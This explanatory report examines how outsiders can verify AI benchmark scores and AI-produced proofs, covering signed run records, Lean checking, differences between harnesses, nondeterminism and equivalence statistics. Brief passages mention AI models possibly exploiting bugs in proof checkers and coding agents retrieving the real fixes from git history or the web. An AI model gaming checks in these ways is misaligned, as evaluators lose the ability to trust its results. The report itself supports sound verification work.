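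The tool also makes it harder to hide bad runs. The service registers each run when it ends, including runs that failed or that the author interrupted, and the final record shows how many there were. In one public example, a small language model was trained in 2 hours and 23 minutes, and the record lists one run, with no failures or interruptions. But authors can still do trial runs outside the tool and turn it on only for the run they intend to publish.

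A signature also does not prove that the printed number is true. A script could keep the graphics card busy for two hours and then print "72%", and K-Veritas would accurately record both. Keita and Homan reply that such a forger would have to do most of the work of real research. That is less reassuring for AI tests, because a developer could run the whole test properly on a different model snapshot from the one it names. If the harness reaches the model over a network, the record covers the harness but not the model. Verifying the model requires attestation by the hardware that runs it.

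Keita and Homan acknowledge that their tool cannot defend against a manipulated operating system or a stolen signing key. They offer companies a minimal version that records only final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it leaves out the hardware readings that expose crude fakes. A version for AI agents may be more useful to outside checkers. It logs each designated action before it takes effect and links each entry to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or reorder steps in a transcript without detection.

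### Proofs that anyone can check

The source of some outputs hardly matters. A mathematical proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it, and Lean is about as reliable a proof checker as exists. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a conventional paper. Outsiders confirmed it within a day without needing the model that had helped to find it.

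"Checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask about such a proof, especially if an AI wrote it. The community asked all four about Alpöge's proof.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they think it means. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural-looking Lean version is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. By Xena's count, OpenAI's October papers include 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem.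 One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

Whether the code compiles can depend on hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines used up the memory on the author's computer. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

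*Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.

Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why one checker is not enough. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

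The checks are now fairly easy to repeat. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, its hashes and the commands. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on a large server. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo and shares the scripts and a log of the problems encountered. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's product helped to check Anthropic's result. This matters little, because the verdicts came from the checking programs, which many other people could run.

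A person can check Lean proofs without understanding the mathematics. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports downloading all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". But judging whether each proof matches its paper still takes a mathematician.

### Who did the work, and how often it fails

The Lean files establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They are also strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude could produce a proof together, since nobody had one to copy. By contrast, Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Anthropic's internal model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem by following an account of the proof from 1995, so its achievement was to turn a known argument into complete, checkable code.

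The validity of the Riemann proof does not depend on how much of it was Claude's work, and the files do not show Claude's share. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right comparable situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the proof took extensive human guidance over a period of months and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's timeline of the main advances covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, though he also mentions working with Claude on other things in recent months. A transcript of the sessions would help to settle how much each contributed.

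Even with a transcript, readers might not be able to tell the model's ability from its user's. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but does not know how much of that is skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. Someone else with the same model might get much less from it.

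The effort behind a result is also hard to verify. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time. Reaching a solution took 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. OpenAI is the only source for these figures, and checking the proof in Lean cannot confirm them or show where the ideas came from, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge, has questioned whether their private sessions with OpenAI's Codex informed the company's work.

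Readers also can't tell from a correct proof how often the model fails. OpenAI's 722 papers would suggest a very reliable system if its models had attempted 1,000 problems and a much less reliable one if they had attempted 100,000, but the published proofs would be the same. To estimate a success rate, an outsider needs a list of problems fixed in advance and the outcome of every attempt.

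## Running the same test again on a publicly available model

When a model is on sale or free to download, an outsider can give it a fixed list of problems and record every outcome, including failures, but few people do. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the roughly 50,000 pairs of model and test in their database had scores from only one party. They could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of the 94 differences are probably due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. Still, an outsider who repeats a published test should expect to get a different score and to have to investigate why.

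### Getting the same questions

Many popular tests are public, so this step often requires only a download. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems reported in open-source Python software, which the model has to fix. But testers often run fewer than 500. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of new models, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses 484 problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later got all 500 to work.

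These omissions are at least documented, and their effect is small. Epoch AI calculated that dropping its 16 tasks would change one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. If a developer left out 23 of 500 tasks and reported 72% on the rest, the score on all 500 would be between 68.7% (if the model failed all 23) and 73.3% (if it passed them all).

Corrections to the questions can matter more. Epoch AI also maintains FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original set. Running the new version therefore can't confirm or refute a score from 2025. Only 12 of the problems are public, so almost everyone depends on Epoch AI to run the test. OpenAI, which helped pay for FrontierMath, has access to some of the private problems.

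### Rebuilding the harness

Developers often name the tools they gave a model but leave out the rest of the harness. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces how the tools changed from release to release. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then dropped the planning tool for Claude 4. Google gave Gemini 3 a command line, a file tool and a way to submit its answer. OpenAI published many of its results without describing how it ran the test.

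An outsider rebuilding a harness also needs the exact prompts and the rules for when the model has to stop. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, measured the effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's published scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 with scores from new runs in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line.

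| Model | OpenAI's score | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

If CAIS had used only Terminus-2, it might have concluded that OpenAI had overstated the mini model's score by 16 points. Using Codex closed about 12 points of that gap. Smaller models depended more on the harness, which fits Epoch AI's observation that weaker models are more sensitive to it. CAIS considers OpenAI's figures reproduced, although all three scores it measured with Codex were 0.3 to 3.7 points lower.

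The harness also controls what the model can look up. CAIS learned that models with a command line could find the real fix in a project's git history (its record of past changes) or fetch the repaired code from the internet. CAIS therefore hid the history and blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. Epoch AI removes the later history and cuts off the network. If a developer's report does not mention these precautions, an outsider who takes them may get a lower score and not know why.

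### Matching the settings

Reuel and colleagues checked results for basic settings and found that 95.6% lacked the limit on answer length and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For tests in which the model works as an agent, no result included the limits on its work. Some reports are better. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists its standard conditions as maximum effort, default sampling settings and an average over five trials.

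Some of the missing details hardly matter. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance alone can produce differences of that size.

The prompt can also affect scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order, and contains no mathematical advice. CAISI does not explain the drop, but the grader may have had more trouble finding the answer without the fixed format.

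The connection to the model can also change the result. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. With open models, outsiders often rent access from a hosting company. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* (2026) reports that in Epoch AI's experiments with these companies, GLM-4.6 scored from about 80% to below 40% on GPQA Diamond. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests during busy periods. At one host, the requested effort level for gpt-oss did not get through, so the model did equally well at "low", "medium" and "high". Epoch AI deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so a careful tester would see smaller differences.

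Even the amount of memory on an agent's computer can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at first did not match the official leaderboard. Each task in the test has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed any task that exceeded this amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. Up to 6% of Anthropic's tasks were failing because of technical errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

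Anthropic then ran the same model in the same harness under six resource limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6, so the model was solving tasks it could not solve with fewer resources. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages and run out of memory before they have written any code. SWE-bench needs less memory, and a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.5 points to its score. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

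### Matching the attempts and the grader

Developers change how many attempts they average from one model to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. An outsider could average over either 5 or 25 attempts and expect about the same score.

The number of attempts matters much more when the developer combines them into one answer. For AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer to each question. It used 64 answers per question for o1 and 8 for o3. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority of 8 answers is right about 71% of the time and the majority of 64 about 95%. If the model gets the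 question right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, and the majority of 64 is right only about 5% of the time.

A developer could use voting without disclosing it. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own and found none. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. For Grok 4, the figures were 87.5% and 87%. None of the differences for the leading models was statistically significant.

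When the grader is a published program, an outsider still needs the right version. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 and differs only in its checking programs, according to the list of tests that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*. If an AI model does the grading, an outsider needs to know which model it was and its instructions. Epoch AI warns that the choice of a second model can have a sizable impact, both when it marks answers and when it plays the customer in a test such as tau-bench, but gives no figure. A grader may also require something that the task never mentioned. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of a task that doesn't specify where to save a file, although the grader looks for it in one particular place. The same model would then get a better score with a harness whose prompt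 happens to mention the location.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester involved several of these steps. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, it claimed that o3 could solve 25% of FrontierMath's problems. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI got a score of about 10% in April 2025, after o3 had been released.

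OpenAI had disclosed how it reached the higher figure. According to Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25, o teste independente diz tente 10* (2025), its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that o3 scored over 25% with aggressive test-time compute settings, meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each problem. The December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's.

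BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports two further explanations. Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test had 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was "a different model" that OpenAI had tuned for chat and product use. Every version on sale also used less computing power than the one the foundation had tested. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

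Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes, because the December model never went on sale. Epoch AI's result shows that customers would not have gotten the announced performance from the model they could buy, but it does not show that the 25% was false.

### Disagreements in 2026

Because DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are public, the outside tester could at least be sure of having the right model. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's published scores as 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 90.1% on GPQA Diamond. CAISI (2026) downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and got 74% and 90%.

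The close match on GPQA Diamond makes it unlikely that CAISI set up the model incorrectly, so the gap of almost 7 points on SWE-bench Verified probably comes from the way it ran that test. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and suspects that its prompt, harness and token budget are the reasons. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, counting each input token as a fraction of an output token. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens, plus 20 million that the model re-reads. CAISI has not measured how much each factor contributes.

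Epoch AI has had the same problem. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts GPT-5.1 at 68% in Epoch AI's harness, compared with 76.3% in OpenAI's own report. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, computing environments and token limits and retested important models. Their scores improved significantly, though the models were the same, so an outside tester's lower score can be a result of the tester's setup.

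Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 depended on the harness. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives the model 82.7% in mini-SWE-agent, the simple harness that Anthropic used. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists it at 78.9% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI used this lower score when it compared Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6. Both scores are legitimate, but each company chose the one that suited it better. The two runs may also have differed in memory limits or other settings, so the harness may not explain the whole gap.

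Independent scores are sometimes higher than the developer's. CAIS measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% on SWE-Bench Pro using the bare Terminus-2 harness, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%. It measured Opus 4.5 at 51.4%, almost the same as Anthropic's 51.6%. CAIS does not explain why its score for Opus 4.6 was higher than Anthropic's.

Tabbit relays a note in which Anthropic compares its own runs of Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, with the public leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 scored lower in Anthropic's runs (29.0%) than on the leaderboard (30.0%), while Claude Fable 5 scored higher (24.7%, compared with 21.4%). Anthropic attributes both gaps to chance. Tabbit concludes from the same figures that the harness alone can materially change a score, but they are poor evidence for that because the test has only 70 tasks, and even the larger gap amounts to little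 more than two of them.

Outside testers also disagree with each other. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Vals AI measured it at 85.0%. Both used maximum effort and allowed fallback models. The remaining possible causes are the harness, the resource limits and the choice of fallback models. If only one of these scores existed, readers would probably treat it as the definitive independent result.

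### How Artificial Analysis sets its own conditions

Artificial Analysis applies its own test procedure to every model rather than recreating each developer's setup. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article about version 4 of Artificial Analysis's index, explains that all models received identical prompts without worked examples. For tasks that required tools, the models had a command line and web access. Reasoning effort and temperature could vary between models.

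In version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis also fixes the number of runs, the grader and the counting rule for each test. Several are its own versions of other organisations' tests. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, but the index uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The index also uses the 40 hardest of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2.

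The result is a new measurement, made under the same conditions for every model. Because the questions are different, a score on HLE-Diamond can't confirm OpenAI's 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, and a large gap between the two scores would not mean that OpenAI had made a mistake. The index is better than a table of developers' scores for comparing models, because no developer chose the conditions for its own entry.

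Readers have to trust Artificial Analysis in turn, because five of the nine tests in version 5 of its index, with 60% of the total weight, use private questions. Developers can't train on private questions as easily, but outsiders can't re-run most of the index either. Epoch AI's results on public tests are easier to check because it publishes code very close to what it ran, uses each model's default temperature and adds no general instructions to the prompt. For SWE-bench Verified, readers can look up the full prompt in Epoch AI's online logs.

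### When a standard harness understates a model

Developers can object that a common harness is not neutral. They train models to work with particular tools, so a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones even if it is just as capable. Results on coding tests support this objection. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the common harness. Claude Fable 5's score fell less, from 83.1% in Claude Code to 80.4% in Terminus 2.

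Using a standard harness can even reverse a ranking. In the developers' own reports on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. When CAIS ran both in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. CAIS's result is more useful for judging which model works better with a plain command line, but a company that is going to give its programmers Codex would learn more from the test in Codex.

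The objection is strongest when the better harness is a product that customers can use, such as Codex or Claude Code. Epoch AI now tests models in both. The objection is weaker when a developer uses an internal harness that nobody else can obtain. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model invites "hill-climbing", or adjusting the harness until the score on that particular test goes up. The higher score might then reflect the adjustments more than anything a customer would notice. The objection is also weak for question-and-answer tests such as GPQA Diamond, where outsiders have matched developers' scores with their own simple setups.

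Developers sometimes compare their model's score in a favourable harness with a rival's score in an ordinary one. The argument about familiar tools can't justify this, because it applies equally to the rival. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that outside auditors run a model in both the company's harness and a standard one and publish both results. This costs more, but readers could see how much of a score depends on the developer's own tools.

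### What the developer of the 72% model should disclose

For an outsider to re-run the invented developer's coding test, the developer would have to publish at least the following:

- the exact model version and the interface through which customers can reach it, along with any safeguards and fallback models that were active
- the version of the test and the identifiers of all 500 tasks, including any that the developer changed or left out
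- the harness code, or the name and version of a public harness, with the full prompts, the tools and the rules on internet access
- the reasoning effort, the temperature, the time limit, and the token limits for each answer and each task
- the processing power and memory for each task, both the guaranteed amount and the level at which the system kills the task
- the number of attempts per task, how the developer combined them, and how it counted crashes and refusals
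- the version of the checking programs or, for an AI grader, the model, its settings and its instructions
- the item-level results, so that an outsider who gets 66% can see which tasks came out differently

Most of this would fit on a page or in a small data file. Of these items, a developer is most likely to regard the harness code as a trade secret. If it keeps the code private, it could publish a second score from a public harness, such as 67% in Terminus-2. An outsider who also gets about 67% with that harness has good evidence that they are using the right model in the right way, much as CAISI did when it matched DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. Readers would then have to take the developer's word only for the 5 points that its own harness added.

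## Deciding whether two scores agree

Suppose an outsider obtains everything on that list, re-runs the invented developer's 500 tasks and gets 68% instead of 72%. The gap could come from a detail the developer left out of its report. It could also be chance, since even the developer would probably not get exactly 72% again.

### Why identical runs differ

The most familiar cause of score differences between runs is sampling. At any temperature above zero, a language model picks each token partly at random. One different word early in a coding task can lead the model to open a different file and write a different program. Some measures are much more sensitive to this than others. In the security-flaw study that Angermeir and colleagues re-ran, precision (the share of flagged programs that had a flaw) ranged from 50% to 82%, while accuracy under the same configuration stayed between 50% and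 54%.

Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get the same result down to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the answers differ because graphics chips do many calculations at once.

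The larger cause is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the chip splits up long sums. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

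Engineers can remove this effect by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with ordinary software and only one with this "batch-invariant" method. vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs for running language models, now each have a mode based on it.

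These modes do not yet work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by varying the batches and three other things a server may change while it runs, such as whether it reuses earlier calculations, and checking whether the model's raw scores for the next token matched bit for bit. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, none did, and they matched in only 27% to 57% of comparisons. Their own program, Vosti, matched in every comparison on seven models, and they proved mathematically that its design has this property. Not every mismatch would change an answer, but a long task has many chances for one to do so.

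Speed has been the other obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a server's total throughput by 56%, and suggested this may be why people mostly used such modes for debugging and verification. Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant software. Vosti is also faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

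By late 2026, someone who runs an open model on their own computers can often eliminate the batching effect by choosing a tested combination of model and software. A customer of a hosted model must rely on the provider to do this. The guarantee of identical results also covers only one fixed configuration, so it does not extend to an outsider with different chips. Nor does determinism make a score more accurate, because if the developer's 72% was high by chance, an exact repeat would also give 72%.

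Scores on tests that give the model tools can also vary because the tools change. A search engine may return different pages a week later, or an outside service may be down for an hour. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on such unstable interfaces, and its testing software can retry tasks that failed for temporary reasons. Retrying is sensible, but a tester needs to decide beforehand which failures count as temporary, because retrying only failed tasks can raise the score but not lower it.

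AI graders add their own variation because their verdicts on the same answer can differ, and some also change the standard they apply.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

An audit published by Vaghasiya and colleagues in July 2026 shows how large the combined effect can be. It used LiveMCPBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks with a large collection of software tools. The team ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, on the same 95 tasks 23 times with the standard grading procedure. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

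The grader is a language model that first reads the task and lists the key points a good solution should cover, then judges the tested model's work against that list. It writes a new list on every run, so the same work can be held to a stricter standard in one run than in another. The test comes with steps written by people, but the software uses them only if the grader fails to produce a list. The default grader, GPT-4.1 mini, is also weaker than the one the test's creators recommend.

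Each run included new work by the model as well as new grading, so the audit cannot show how much of the variation came from the grader. To find out, someone would have to grade the same set of transcripts repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with a new list each time. This would not require running the tested model again.

The standard deviation of 5.4 points is more useful to someone planning a re-run than the 18.9-point spread between the best and worst runs, because the spread tends to grow with the number of runs. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2), so two testers with identical setups would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. If each tester averaged five runs, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 3.4 points.

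### Comparing 72% with 68%

Most developers don't publish 23 runs, so an outsider usually has to estimate the role of chance from a single score. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a score is roughly the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 72% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.72 × 0.28/500), or 2.0 percentage points. For a score of 68%, it is 2.1 points.

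If the outsider knows only the two totals, the simplest approach is to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.0² + 2.1²), or about 2.9 points. A 4-point gap is about 1.4 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, so the outsider could not reasonably accuse the developer of anything.

But the two runs used the same tasks, and this calculation ignores that. Part of the 2.9 points represents the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks, which affected both runs equally. With item-level results, the outsider can compare the runs task by task:

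| | Passed in the re-run | Failed in the re-run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed in the developer's run | 325 | 35 | 360 |
| Failed in the developer's run | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| Total | 340 | 160 | 500 |

The 450 tasks with the same outcome in both runs contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the 35 tasks that passed only the first time and the 15 that passed only the second time. If *b* and *c* stand for these two numbers, the paired standard error is

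√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*,

which is √(50 − 0.8)/500, or about 1.4 points. The 4-point gap is now almost three times the standard error. If each of the 50 tasks had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than 1% of the time.

So the item-level results make the difference between the two scores very hard to explain by chance, even though the totals alone are compatible with chance. The paired result does not identify the cause, which could be the harness, a memory limit or a different snapshot. It also assumes that the tasks vary independently. If a server outage during the re-run made 20 tasks fail together, the calculation would greatly understate the role of chance, so the outsider should look at the 35 tasks before drawing conclusions.

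Task results in the LiveMCPBench runs may not have been independent either. With 95 tasks and a mean of 69.4%, the first formula gives 4.7 points. Independent variation across repeated runs of the same tasks could produce that much only if the model had the same 69.4% chance on every task, and it could not produce more. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails would lower the figure. The observed 5.4 points is slightly higher. With only 23 runs, the excess may be chance, but either the result on nearly every task was close to a weighted coin toss, or something on some days raised or lowered the results on many tasks together.

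### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

An outsider with a small budget might re-run only 50 of the 500 tasks. Suppose the model passed 72% of those 50 in the developer's run and 60% in the re-run. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 9.4 points, so even this 12-point gap is not statistically significant. Many readers would take a report of "no significant difference" as confirmation of the developer's score, but the fewer tasks a re-run includes, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

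Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, shows that this problem is common in the neighbouring field of model compression. Developers often compress a model to reduce its memory use and then state that it performs as well as the original. In the 16 such claims Singh examined, no developer stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equal or released the item-level results needed to check the claim. Singh also compared the item-level records of compressed and original models in 1,707 public test results. Of the older results, 69% were too uncertain to show either a real difference or equality within 2 points, as were 78% of the newer ones, although the newer compression methods changed the models less.

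In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two models had solved different sets of questions. An outsider who also gets 72% has therefore not shown that the model is the same one. Two runs of a single model also differ on some tasks, so the outsider should run the test twice and count how many outcomes change between runs.

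An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on agreement. The tester takes these steps:

1. Choose a tolerance before running anything, for example 3 points in either direction.
2. Run the test and calculate the difference between the scores and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the difference.
4. Conclude that the scores agree only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

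Statisticians call this method "two one-sided tests", because one test has to rule out that the new score is too low and the other that it is too high. Each test has a 5% error rate, so the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%.

The laboratory mentioned near the start of this report passed 358 tasks, or 71.6%. Suppose 26 tasks passed only in the developer's run and 24 only in the laboratory's. The difference is 0.4 points, with a paired standard error of 1.4 and an interval from −1.9 to 2.7 points. The scores therefore agree within 3 points, but the laboratory can't confirm that they agree within 2. If it had only the totals, the interval would run from −4.3 to 5.1 points, and the laboratory couldn't confirm agreement even within 5.

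For the re-run that scored 68%, the paired interval is 1.7 to 6.3 points. This rules out a difference of zero, but not one smaller than the 3-point tolerance. The scores therefore differ, but it is not yet clear whether the difference exceeds the tolerance. More runs could settle that.

Small tolerances are expensive. If two setups are truly equal and the tester wants an 80% chance of confirming it, the number of tasks needed is about

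*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d*/*m*²,

where *d* is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the runs and *m* is the tolerance. With 10% of outcomes differing, as in the invented case, a tolerance of 5 points takes about 340 tasks, 3 points takes about 950, and 1 point takes about 8,600. To confirm a score to within a tenth of a point, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode, a tester would need more than 850,000.

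Singh gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282. That value would be right for a single one-sided test, but equivalence requires passing two such tests, and with 0.842 the chance of passing both is 60%, not the 80% Singh states. Singh's published sample sizes should therefore be about 39% larger. The correction does not affect Singh's more surprising point that the number of questions needed depends on how many outcomes change, not on how hard the test is. By Singh's figures, the difficult science test GPQA needs about a third as many questions as the easier MMLU.

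### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance has to come from outside the data, because any result would pass if the tolerance were wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest tolerance that each of its results would have passed, but notes that this figure only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models with similar results were equivalent, using a tolerance of 5 points set beforehand. It justified this choice by the gap of 30 to 48 points between these models and another group, and it also reported results for tolerances of 3 and 7 points.

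The natural way to set the tolerance for a published AI score is by what the developer concludes from it. If the developer of the 72% model claims a 3-point lead over a rival, a re-run with a 5-point tolerance can't support that claim. The same tolerance is strict enough if the developer claims only a large improvement over a predecessor that scored 40%.

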